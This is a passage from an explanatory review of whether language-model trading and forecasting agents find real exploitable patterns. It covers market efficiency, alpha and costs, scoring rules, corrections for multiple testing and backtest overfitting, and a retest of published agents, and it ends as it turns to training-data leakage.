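# Whether language-model agents can find exploitable patterns in markets and forecasts

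## What it means for an agent to find an exploitable pattern

An exploitable pattern is a regularity in past data that continues in new data and is strong enough to be worth acting on. Investors look for such patterns in share prices and company accounts, bettors in match results, and forecasters in the probabilities that crowds assign to events. Since about 2022, researchers have also searched for them with language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) collected 185 studies, up to September 2026, on trading systems that use language models and on the components of those systems. In 80 of the studies, the system issued trades and the researchers measured the results in a live market, a simulated market or a backtest, which simulates a strategy on past data.

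Here, an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, for example to run code or place orders, and receives the results. The harness is the software around the model that supplies data and memory and carries out the model's actions.

To find an exploitable pattern in the strict sense tested here, an agent must derive a signal from data without being given ready-made predictors. A signal is a rule that turns information available now into a prediction of a later return or outcome. It must still predict out-of-sample, on data that played no part in choosing it, and the profit from acting on it must exceed the costs. Ready-made predictors are excluded because an agent given a well-known one would only have to apply it. The out-of-sample test is needed because a rule will nearly always seem to fit the data that suggested it. Profit must exceed costs because many real regularities are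 too small to cover the cost of trading on them.

### Three abilities behind one profit figure

An agent's profit in a test depends on three abilities. To discover a signal, the agent must propose a relation from the data that nobody gave it. To judge the signal, it must work out whether the relation will hold on new data, which depends partly on how many relations it tried before choosing this one. To act on the signal, it must decide how much to stake and when, and stop once the signal no longer works. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, if it finds a rule that earns 0.10% per trade before costs, but buying and selling costs 0.15%, it has discovered a real signal but loses 0.05% each time it trades on it.

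Some evidence that good forecasters are not necessarily good investors predates trading agents. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that ran live over twelve four-week rounds from March 2022. It covered 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are funds that trade like shares. For each asset, teams stated the probability that its return would rank in the best fifth of the hundred, the next fifth and so on, and separately how much they would invest. The organisers found no clear connection between forecasting and investment results. On average, the best forecasters built rather inefficient portfolios, and the best investors had submitted less accurate forecasts. A good score on one task was therefore poor evidence of ability on the other. But twelve rounds leave a lot of room for luck in an investment ranking, and luck would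 blur a real connection, so the result does not prove that forecasts are useless to an investor.

A trading system can also profit without its language model discovering anything. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language-model analysts advise a portfolio that already favours stocks with strong recent returns. Its paper account (simulated money at a real broker) gained 34.5% between March 11 and August 28, 2026, against 14.4% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. But the account ran on deterministic fallbacks, which are fixed rules that stand in for the language model's output, so the 20-point lead did not come from a signal that a language model found during those months. The account also fell further from its peak than SPY did.

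A tester can measure each ability separately by holding the others fixed. For example, the tester can give every agent the same signal and compare how they trade on it, or apply one fixed trading rule to the signals that different agents propose.

### From raw data to engineered features

How much an agent has discovered depends on what it had to start with. Raw data are recorded prices, volumes, accounts or match events that nobody has yet turned into predictors. A rolling volatility, such as the standard deviation of the last 20 daily returns, is derived, because someone has picked a window and decided that recent variability might matter. An engineered feature is a predictor that people built from raw data in advance, such as a published momentum factor. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, constructs a momentum factor by ranking stocks on their return from six months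 ago to one month ago and subtracting the return of the worst third from that of the best third. The window, the skipped month and the thirds are all choices, and the idea draws on a long line of earlier research. An agent that receives a momentum score and buys the highest-scoring stocks has carried out a known strategy.

Many studies described as using raw data fall in the middle of this scale. In Wang's benchmark, for example, the agent reads several indicators for each of 56 large US companies. These are returns over 1, 5 and 21 days, the distance of the price from its 20-, 50- and 200-day averages and from its 52-week high, and the relative strength index, which compares the size of recent gains and losses. The agent also reads a news score that the harness computes from a list of finance words. None of these inputs is a finished strategy, but each directs the agent toward a kind of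 pattern that traders have already looked for.

Even the rawest data that trading agents receive is usually already summarized. Xia and colleagues report that most agents take in bars, which give the opening, highest, lowest and closing price of a period, along with the volume. A daily bar therefore reduces all of a day's trades to five numbers. Few systems use the order book, which lists waiting buy and sell orders, or detailed company accounts. Language models' training data also includes descriptions of momentum, so an agent that computes it from prices alone may be recalling it rather than discovering it.

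### Why exploitable patterns are rare

Exploitable patterns are rare because whoever finds one has a reason to trade on it, and the trading tends to remove it. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama efficient markets and the Nobel Prize* explains that when a signal points to high future values and the price does not yet reflect it, competing traders buy, which raises the price until trading on the signal is no longer profitable.

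Fama put the argument in a form that applies to any trading system at once. Let $\Phi_t$ be the information available at time $t$, and let $z_{j,t+1}$ be the surprise in the next return of asset $j$, meaning the return minus what the market expected given $\Phi_t$. If prices fully reflect $\Phi_t$, the surprise averages zero given that information. Now take any rule that uses $\Phi_t$ to decide how much money, $a_j(\Phi_t)$, to put into each asset. Its expected gain beyond the normal return on those assets is

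$$\sum_j a_j(\Phi_t)\, E(z_{j,t+1} \mid \Phi_t) = 0,$$

since every term in the sum is zero. The cleverness of the rule makes no difference. Fama then sorted the tests by what goes into $\Phi_t$: past prices alone (the weak form), all public information (the semi-strong form), or private information as well (the strong form). An agent that reads only price histories is up against the weak form. Once it also reads accounts and news, it is up against the semi-strong form. The same reasoning carries over to bookmakers' odds and prediction markets, where a price likewise sums up what other people know.

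Taken literally, the argument defeats itself, because nobody would pay for research if prices already contained its results. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) make this point in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* with a model in which an asset pays $u = \theta + \varepsilon$. A trader can learn $\theta$ by paying a cost $c$, nobody can learn $\varepsilon$, and traders who do not pay see only the price. If the price revealed $\theta$ completely, every paying trader would do just as well without paying, so all of them would stop. The price would then contain no information, and someone could profit by researching again, so no stable state exists. A stable state becomes possible when the supply of the asset varies at random, because traders who see only the price cannot tell whether a high price reflects good news or scarce supply.

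For the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solve (normally distributed payoffs, and traders with constant risk aversion $a$), the equilibrium condition rearranges to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u \mid \text{price})}{\mathrm{Var}(u \mid \theta)} = e^{2ac}.$$

The left side is the ratio of the variance faced by a trader who sees only the price to the variance faced by one who has done the research. With free information the ratio is 1 and research gives no advantage. With $ac = 0.05$ it is about 1.11, so the researcher faces roughly a tenth less variance. This reduction is just large enough to cover the cost of the research, so in this model a trader who pays the going rate ends up no better off than one who pays nothing. This suggests that a language-model agent gains only if its research is cheaper or better than that of its rivals, and that the gain shrinks as the rivals acquire similar agents.

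Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, called the extreme version of market efficiency "surely false" because information and trading cost money. He thought a more sensible, weaker version was that prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on more of it would no longer cover the expense. A pattern can therefore persist indefinitely if exploiting it would cost more than it earns.

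*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examines how long larger patterns last, using 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 academic studies. For each predictor, McLean and Pontiff formed a portfolio that buys the fifth of stocks with the most favourable values and sells short the fifth with the least favourable, and they tracked it through three periods.

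| Period | Average return per month |
|---|---|
| The original study's own sample | 0.582% |
| After the sample ended, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

McLean and Pontiff used a regression that compares each predictor with itself over time, and estimated that returns fell 26% after the original sample ended and 58% after publication. Flukes in the original data can explain at most the 26%, because some traders probably learned of the predictors before publication. McLean and Pontiff estimate that publication itself caused the remaining 32 points. Their tests rejected both a complete disappearance of returns and no change. Predictors with the highest original returns lost the most, and predictors in stocks that are cheap to trade earned less after publication than those in illiquid, volatile stocks, as one would expect if traders were competing the profits away.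 Predictors that use only price and trading data fell furthest, though the difference from other kinds was not statistically significant. One exception, which they cite from earlier work, is momentum, whose returns rose after its publication in 1993.

These returns are before trading costs. Chen and Velikov (2023) studied 204 published predictors in the era of modern trading technology, since the early 2000s. After they subtracted the gap between buying and selling prices and allowed for decay after publication, the average predictor had an expected return of 0.04 per cent a month. Methods that combine many predictors netted around 0.2 per cent. So an agent that rediscovers a published predictor has found a real pattern, but one that earns almost nothing after costs. An agent that claims several per cent a month from daily prices is claiming far more than the published research suggests is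 likely.

### Return, cost and alpha

A portfolio's return over a period is its change in value plus any dividends, divided by its starting value. Trading costs, which grow with the amount of trading, include commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the price movement that a large order causes. Wang charges a base cost of 5 basis points (0.05%) on each purchase or sale. At that rate alone, an agent that replaces its whole portfolio every week pays 10 basis points a week, or about 5.2% a year. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues surveyed, only 47 had an explicit account of transaction costs, and only 50 had a chronological data split.

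The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to its variability. It is the average return above the risk-free rate, usually the yield on short-term government bills, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Analysts usually annualize it. Costs can reduce the ratio substantially. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 trading studies, reports that in a one-year reproduction of TradingAgents, a system that splits the work among several language-model roles, the Sharpe ratio on five stocks was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

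The usual measure of a signal that has not yet been turned into a portfolio is its information coefficient, the correlation between the signal's scores and the returns that follow. Good values are low by the standards of other fields. In the early research that Fama reviews, less than 1% of the variance in a single stock's short-term returns was predictable, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.1.

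None of this shows where a return came from. A portfolio earns part of its return just by holding the market or a common style such as growth stocks. That part is its exposure, also called beta. Alpha is the average return left after exposures. To separate them, Wang regresses each day's return over T-bills on four factors:

$$r_t - r_{f,t} = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{MKT}_t + \beta_2\,\text{SIZE}_t + \beta_3\,\text{GROWTH}_t + \beta_4\,\text{MOM}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

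Here $r_t$ is the portfolio's return and $r_{f,t}$ is the T-bill return. MKT is the return of SPY minus that of T-bills, SIZE is the return of small companies minus that of SPY, GROWTH is the return of the Nasdaq 100 index minus that of SPY, and MOM is the momentum factor from above. The $\beta$ coefficients are the portfolio's exposures to these factors. Because the errors $\varepsilon_t$ average zero over the sample, alpha equals the portfolio's average excess return minus the sum of each exposure times its factor's average return.

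In a hypothetical year, T-bills return 4%, the index 14% and the Nasdaq 100 20%. An agent's portfolio returns 18%, beating the index by 4 points. The regression estimates the portfolio's market exposure at 1.1, its growth exposure at 0.5, and its size and momentum exposures at zero. The calculation below ignores compounding.

| Component | Exposure | Factor return | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
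| Market | 1.1 | 10% | 11% |
| Growth | 0.5 | 6% | 3% |
| Size and momentum | 0 | – | 0% |
| Alpha | – | – | 0% |
| Return above T-bills | – | – | 14% |

The exposures explain all 14 points, so alpha is zero. An investor could have earned the same 18% without picking stocks by putting 60% of their money into an index fund and 50% into a Nasdaq 100 fund, borrowing the extra 10% at the T-bill rate.

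But alpha depends on which factors the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out GROWTH, and growth stocks happened to move independently of the market that year, the same portfolio shows an alpha of 3%. Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem. Any test of whether someone can beat the market also tests the model that defines a normal return, so a surprising result may mean that someone beat the market or that the model is wrong. The usual factors also don't capture everything that affects returns. Wang's 56 stocks, held in equal amounts with no decisions, returned 40.1% in 2020 against 17.2% for SPY, because they were chosen from companies that went on to stay large. No factor in the regression measures this hindsight, so an agent's return should also be compared with the return on all 56 stocks.

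### Scoring probabilities

When an agent's output is a probability, it can be scored more simply, with the Brier score or log loss. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls both proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. They differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. A 99% forecast for an event that doesn't happen adds 0.98 to the Brier sum, where the most a single forecast can add is 1, and 4.6 to the log-loss sum, where there is no maximum.

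Suppose a prediction market prices an event at 60%, an agent predicts 70%, and the true probability is 70%. The agent's expected Brier score is 0.210, compared with 0.220 for the market, and its expected log loss is 0.611, compared with 0.632. These gaps are small, even though the agent's edge, the amount by which its predictions beat those implied by the price, is large by the standards of a competitive market. A single event can't reveal the edge, because the market will score better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. A contract that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens has an expected profit of 10 cents, or 8 cents after a 2-cent fee. If the true probability were 61%, an agent that knew it would still have a better expected score than the market, but it would lose an average of 1 cent per contract after the fee.

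## Telling skill from luck when many strategies are tried

When someone tries many strategies on the same data and keeps the best one, part of its measured return is luck, and luck does not carry over to new data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) demonstrated this in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*. They generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, as a random walk, in which each step is independent of the steps before it. They then tested 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the day of entry, the number of days held, the loss at which to exit, and whether the trade was a bet on a rise or a fall. The best version entered on the eleventh business day of the month, held for four days and had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test on that version alone gave a probability of less than 1% that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero. The true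 value was zero, and the test was misleading because it did not account for the other versions tried.

### The expected best of N strategies without skill

Suppose that $N$ strategies have no skill and that their results are independent. Over $y$ years, the measured annual Sharpe ratio of each one varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{y}$. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, base their correction for selection on an approximation for the highest of the $N$ values:

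$$E[\max] \approx \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{y}}, \qquad m_N = 0.423\,z_{1/N} + 0.577\,z_{1/(eN)}$$

Here $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$, and $e \approx 2.718$. The weight 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, and 0.423 is one minus that constant. For 1,000 trials the two $z$ values are 3.09 and 3.38, so $m_N$ is 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38, or about 3.26. On one year of data, the luckiest of 1,000 worthless strategies therefore has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.26. On five years of data, this falls by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, to 1.46.

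| Independent trials | One year of data | Five years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 0.86 |

The first few trials inflate the best Sharpe ratio most, because $m_N$ grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which flattens out as $N$ rises. Bailey and colleagues calculate that the expected best Sharpe ratio reaches 1 after seven independent trials on two years of data, or 45 on five years. They also solve the formula for the minimum backtest length, which is the square of $m_N$ divided by the square of the Sharpe ratio in question. With 1,000 trials, a backtest must cover more than ten years for a Sharpe ratio of 1 to exceed the best result expected from luck.

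The same arithmetic applies to other noisy scores. An information coefficient measured on 500 independent observations has a standard error of about 0.045, so the best of 1,000 worthless signals would show a coefficient near 0.15. That is higher than the coefficients of nearly all real signals. The formula therefore matters as much for agents that search for return signals as for agents that trade.

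The formula assumes that the rules are independent, which is a strong assumption. For 8,800 independent rules over four years, it gives about 1.9, but the random-walk experiment produced 1.27, about what 100 independent rules would give. Two rules that enter a day apart hold the same asset on most of the same days, so the second adds little to the search.

How well the selected strategy performs later depends on whether returns have memory. In simulations in which returns had no memory, Bailey and colleagues found that the selected strategies had Sharpe ratios of 1.2 to 2.6 in the half of the data used for selection, but centred on zero in the other half. When they added a slow pull back toward a long-run level, the strategies with the best first halves tended to lose money in the second, so choosing the best backtest in such a market is worse than choosing at random.

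### How long a record has to be

Even a strategy that nobody selected needs a long record. Its t-statistic, the measured average divided by its standard error, is approximately the annual Sharpe ratio times $\sqrt{y}$. The usual threshold is 2, so the record must last

$$y = \left(\frac{2}{\text{Sharpe ratio}}\right)^2 \text{ years.}$$

The expected t-statistic reaches the threshold of 2 after 16 years for a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, after four years for a ratio of 1, and after one year for a ratio of 2. Because this is only the expected value, a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would miss the threshold about half the time after 16 years. It would need about 32 years to have an 80% chance of reaching it.

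Recording returns hourly instead of daily barely reduces the standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio, which depends on the number of years recorded. But a strategy that makes many independent bets can have a higher true Sharpe ratio, and then a shorter record is enough to tell skill from luck.

Most tests of language-model agents last a year or less. For one year, the formula gives a 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio that is about 3.9 wide, so a measured ratio of 1.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 3.5. Wang found the same median width across 26 entries on a leaderboard of trading agents.

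### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado's correction replaces the usual comparison with zero by a comparison with the luckiest of the trials. The analyst counts the trials, $N$, and computes the variance $V$ of their Sharpe ratios. The bar is then

$$SR_0 = m_N\sqrt{V},$$

which is the formula for the expected maximum with the measured spread of the trials in place of $1/\sqrt{y}$. The next step is to measure how far the winner's Sharpe ratio lies above the bar, in standard errors, and to convert that distance into a probability:

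$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - s\,SR + \frac{k-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $SR$ is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for daily data), $T$ is the number of periods, $s$ is the skewness of its returns and $k$ is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. The denominator is larger for strategies that earn a little on most days and occasionally lose a lot, because their Sharpe ratios are more uncertain. Analysts read the result as the probability that the strategy is better than selection luck alone would explain, and commonly require at least 0.95.

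Suppose an agent reports an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily data with normally distributed returns. Taken on its own, this result has a t-statistic of 3.4. If the strategy was the best of ten trials whose Sharpe ratios varied as much as luck alone would make them vary, the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck is 0.70. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which corrects for this, is 0.96 and passes the usual 0.95 threshold. If the strategy was the best of 100 such trials, the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck rises to 1.13, and the deflated Sharpe ratio falls to 0.79, which fails the threshold.

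The weak point is therefore the number of trials, which analysts can count in different ways. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 trials into nine clusters of similar strategies and counted each cluster as one independent trial. Over 179 months, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.09 and the bar for nine trials was 0.11, so the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.40. It would have been about 0.02 with 2,304 independent trials and the same spread of Sharpe ratios, and about 0.88 with a single trial.

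Language-model agents produce many near-copies too. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) estimated that 100 strategies proposed by an agent amounted to six to eight independent ones, which lowers the bar from 2.5 standard deviations to between 1.3 and 1.5. Near-copies also shrink the spread $V$, so a search that produces many mediocre variants can lower the bar its strategies must clear.

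On short test periods, the bar can be higher than any plausible strategy could reach. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) logged 545 trials and had 139 test days, which put the bar at 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year. None of its strategies came near that. Failing such a test is only weak evidence against a moderate edge, because 139 days are too few to reveal one.

### White's reality check

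The reality check, which the econometrician Halbert White published in 2000, avoids the need to estimate the number of independent trials. It requires the daily returns of every strategy tried, relative to a benchmark such as the index. The analyst draws blocks of neighbouring days at random from the history, which preserves short-term dependence, and uses the same draw for all strategies. The analyst then subtracts each strategy's average in the real data from its average in the resampled data, to simulate a world in which no strategy beats the benchmark, and records the highest result. The analyst repeats this procedure, say, 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the highest result exceeds the best average in the real data.

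Near-copies of a strategy hardly raise the threshold that the best strategy must pass, because their returns rise and fall together in every repetition of the simulation. But the simulation gives every strategy the same average return as the benchmark, even those that actually did much worse. Including many poor, volatile strategies therefore raises the threshold, which can make the test miss a real edge. The method also assumes that the relevant behaviour of the market stayed the same throughout the sample, and it requires the returns of the rejected strategies, which are lost if the agent deleted its failed scripts.

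### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2015), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, evaluate the procedure for choosing a strategy rather than the strategy chosen. An analyst cuts the history into an even number of blocks, often 16, and forms every possible split of the blocks into two equal halves. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 splits. In each split, the analyst finds the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in one half and looks up its rank in the other. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which that strategy ranks at or below the median in the other half. If only luck separates the strategies, the share should be near one half. The course notes *Backtesting and Validation* recommend rejecting a backtest when this probability is above 0.05.

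A low probability shows that the ranking is stable, but the winner may still lose money. If every candidate loses money, the one that trades least may rank first in every split because it pays the lowest costs. The splits also mix early and late periods, and many use later data to choose a strategy and earlier data to test it, so the method is poor at detecting a signal that worked for ten years and then stopped.

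Neither this method nor the deflated Sharpe ratio protects against look-ahead, the use of information from after the simulated decision. Gençay showed this in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) with a strategy built to use future data. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed both tests completely. Corrections for luck don't catch such a strategy because it really does outperform the other candidates in every part of the history.

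### A higher bar for the t-statistic

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, counted 316 published factors that supposedly explain stock returns, found by thousands of researchers over decades. They argued that a newly discovered factor should have a t-statistic above 3.0 instead of 2.0. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to see why the threshold must rise. It divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To limit the chance of even one false discovery in 316 tests to 5%, each factor must reach a p-value of 0.00016, or a t-statistic of 3.8. A threshold of 3.0 is less strict and accepts that a small share of the discoveries will be false. Raising the threshold from 2.0 to 3.0 also lengthens the record required for a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 from 16 years to 36.

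Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* (2013) uses the same reasoning to reduce, or haircut, the reported Sharpe ratio. The method converts the ratio into a p-value, adjusts the p-value for the number of tests, and converts it back into a ratio. With the Bonferroni correction, a ratio of 1.5 over five years falls to about 0.8 if it was the best of 100 strategies tested.

The fixed bar of 3.0 requires no trial log, which makes it convenient for judging published work but also means it cannot adjust for the number of strategies tried in a particular search. Among 1,000 independent strategies without skill, the probability that at least one exceeds 3.0 is about 74%. Few researchers run 1,000 tests for a paper in a field where one study takes months, but an agent can run that many in one session. Passing the bar is therefore much weaker evidence when the candidate comes from an agent's search.

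### What changes when an agent does the searching

All of these methods depend, directly or indirectly, on knowing what else someone tried. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) points out that it is hard to decide which looks at the data count as tests. This is harder still with an agent that writes and runs its own code. The agent may compute a correlation in a temporary script, see nothing interesting and drop the idea, which is a trial even though no backtest ran. Repeated runs are trials too. In Wang's benchmark, two runs of the same model that differed only by chance ended 5.2 percentage points of return apart on average. If such differences follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will on average end about 7 points above the model's average, so a developer who publishes only that run is reporting a return inflated by luck.

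Gençay's system in *What survives honest evaluation?* closes this gap by restricting the agent to assembling strategies from approved parts instead of writing code. Every candidate passes through one backtest function that records it. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 searched among 453 US stocks, with up to 100 candidates per search and charges for commissions, spreads, price impact and borrowing. A second universe held 39 exchange-traded funds. Every strategy the models discovered failed the evaluation, while passive benchmarks passed. Low statistical power partly explains this outcome. The test periods lasted four and nine years, and a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would produce a 95% interval that excludes zero only about one time in six over four years, and one time in three over nine. The results rule out large edges, but the tests could have missed moderate ones.

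In the later study, *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay moved the correction into the search. The system recalculated the bar after every trial and accepted a candidate only if it was above the bar. Over 53 searches of about 100 candidates each, again with two models, the version with the bar accepted no strategy in 36 of 37 runs, while the version without it reported a strategy in all 16 runs. The bar changed what the agent reported more than the quality of the strategies it found, since the out-of-sample interval for the selected strategies included zero in every variant of the experiment. A rule that stopped the search once the bar had stayed above the best candidate for several trials reached the same outcome after eight or nine trials, at about a twelfth of the cost.

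A complete log still omits the trials that other people ran before the agent started. Gençay points out that someone who fixes a hypothesis in advance and tests it once faces almost no deflation, which is correct if the idea arose independently of the data. But if a language model proposes momentum as its first idea and tests it on US stocks since 1970, the log shows one trial, even though the idea comes from a literature in which researchers kept what worked on those same decades and discarded much of the rest. The 26% fall in returns that McLean and Pontiff found between the end of a study's sample and its publication gives an idea of how much such selection can inflate the returns of a known predictor. For an idea from the literature, only data from after the original study provide a fresh test.

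### Reusing the same holdout

The standard precaution is to set aside some data, called a holdout or validation set, and score strategies on it. This works for one strategy, but once an agent changes the strategy in response to its score, the holdout is no longer out-of-sample. The formula for the expected maximum then applies to the holdout as well, so the best of 100 worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on a one-year holdout.

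Using validation scores to build new strategies can inflate results far more than picking the highest score. Suppose an agent has 100 independent signals, none of which predicts anything, and one year of validation data. It scores each signal, reverses those that lost money, and combines all 100 with equal weights. After the reversals, each signal has an expected validation Sharpe ratio of about 0.8, the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. Combining independent signals multiplies the ratio by the square root of their number, so the combination has an expected validation Sharpe ratio of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Its expected ratio on new data is zero. The formula for 101 trials puts the highest ratio expected from luck at only about 2.5, because it assumes that no trial was built from the results of the others.

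*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to answer many such queries safely. The analyst never sees the holdout and submits each candidate to a program that scores it on both the training data and the holdout. If the two scores agree within a tolerance, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the holdout can no longer be used. In the example above, most of the 100 signals would return their training scores, and the agent could not learn which ones to reverse to fit the holdout.

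Blum and Hardt's Ladder, also from 2015, is a simpler version for competitions. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin. Gençay adapted it to limit the feedback the agent receives.

The reusable holdout's guarantees assume independent observations from an unchanging distribution, and enough of them for the noise to be small compared with the effects of interest. Market data satisfy neither condition well. A year of returns leaves the Sharpe ratio uncertain by one unit, and the holdout's tolerance and noise would have to be about that large, which would hide almost every realistic edge. Football results and resolved forecasting questions come closer to independence, but one season has only a few hundred matches. For markets, it is more dependable to fix the strategy and wait for new data, though this requires the long records calculated above.

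### Backtests and later performance on Quantopian

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 trading algorithms with their performance on at least six months of later data. The algorithms came from Quantopian, a website where members of the public wrote and tested trading strategies. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratio, a correlation below 0.16. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms that their creators had backtested more often, as one would expect if repeated testing fits a strategy to past data.

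The short follow-up period partly explains the weak correlation. Over six months, luck alone gives a Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 across algorithms, even a perfect measure of skill could explain only about 11% of the variation in the later results. The algorithms may therefore differ in skill, but the study shows that ranking them by backtest Sharpe ratio would have done little to identify the better ones. Backtest volatility and maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, were more useful predictors. A machine-learning model that combined many properties of the backtest explained 17% of the variation in later results among algorithms that were not used to train it.

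The link between the number of backtests and how far later performance fell short of them is the finding most relevant to agents, because an agent can run many more backtests than the people studied, who ran theirs by hand. The link is only an association, since weaker algorithms may also have prompted their creators to keep testing.

### FINSABER's retest of language-model strategies

The choice of stocks and dates can also introduce selection bias. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a backtesting framework, FINSABER, to retest two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, under broader conditions. Each agent takes in data such as prices and news for a single stock and decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold. Each agent's original evaluation covered about six months and at most six stocks.

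Li and colleagues began by repeating the test on four well-known stocks over the period that earlier work had used, October 6, 2022 to April 10, 2023, and included a broker's commission. These are the total returns for FinMem:

| Stock | Originally reported | Rerun with GPT-4o-mini | Rerun with GPT-4o | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% | 43.1% |
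| Amazon | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% | 21.2% |

Every rerun came out below the published figure. The two models also differed by 15 to 23 points on each stock, and neither was consistently ahead. When versions of the same agent differ this much, a comparison on four stocks over six months cannot establish that the agent beats the market.

Li and colleagues then extended the test period to 2004–2024, starting later for stocks listed after 2004. On Netflix, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.62, against 0.29 for FinMem and −0.51 for FinAgent. On Tesla, FinMem roughly matched buying and holding, at 0.64 against 0.63. But these stocks are famous because they did well, so choosing them in hindsight favours buying and holding.

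The main test removes this hindsight by choosing stocks from the companies in the S&P 500 at the start of each test window, including those that later left the stock market. One version picked five stocks at random in each window, 91 different stocks in all. Another picked stocks with strong past returns, 84 in all. The table includes ARIMA, a statistical method that long predates language models and forecasts a series from its own past values.

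| Strategy | Random stocks: Sharpe ratio | Random stocks: annual return | Momentum stocks: Sharpe ratio | Momentum stocks: annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 6.7% | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 6.9% | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.10 | 14.0% |

FinAgent had the highest annual return on momentum stocks, but it took much more risk than ARIMA. In a regression on the market's return, its alpha on these stocks was 6.6% (p = 0.35), so chance could easily explain it. None of the alphas that Li and colleagues reported was significant. FinMem traded far more than FinAgent and spent five to nine times as large a share on commissions.

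Buying and holding beat both agents in paired tests, with p-values from 0.012 down to 0.000003. The smallest p-values probably overstate the certainty, because stocks held in the same year tend to move together and so are not independent evidence. But buying and holding did better for random, momentum and low-volatility stocks alike, so the result is unlikely to come from one unlucky selection.

FINSABER does not count how many designs the developers of FinMem and FinAgent tried, so it cannot show how much of the lost performance came from that search and how much from the choice of stocks and dates. It also tested models of the GPT-4o generation, so it provides little evidence about what agents built on the models of late 2026 can do. The models may have read about parts of the test period during training. Li and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since such knowledge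 should have helped the agents, which lost anyway. If an agent had won in those years, it would be unclear whether it had predicted the prices or remembered them.

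## Memory and leaked information in historical tests

A holdout protects a test against a strategy fitted to the test period. That is enough for an ordinary statistical model, which learns only from the data the tester supplies. But a language model has already learned from text its developer collected. For any date before the model's training cutoff (the point after which it has little or no training data), that text may describe what prices did next. The problem also affects forecasts of other events. In the football tests, which are covered later, an agent recalled the result of a match.

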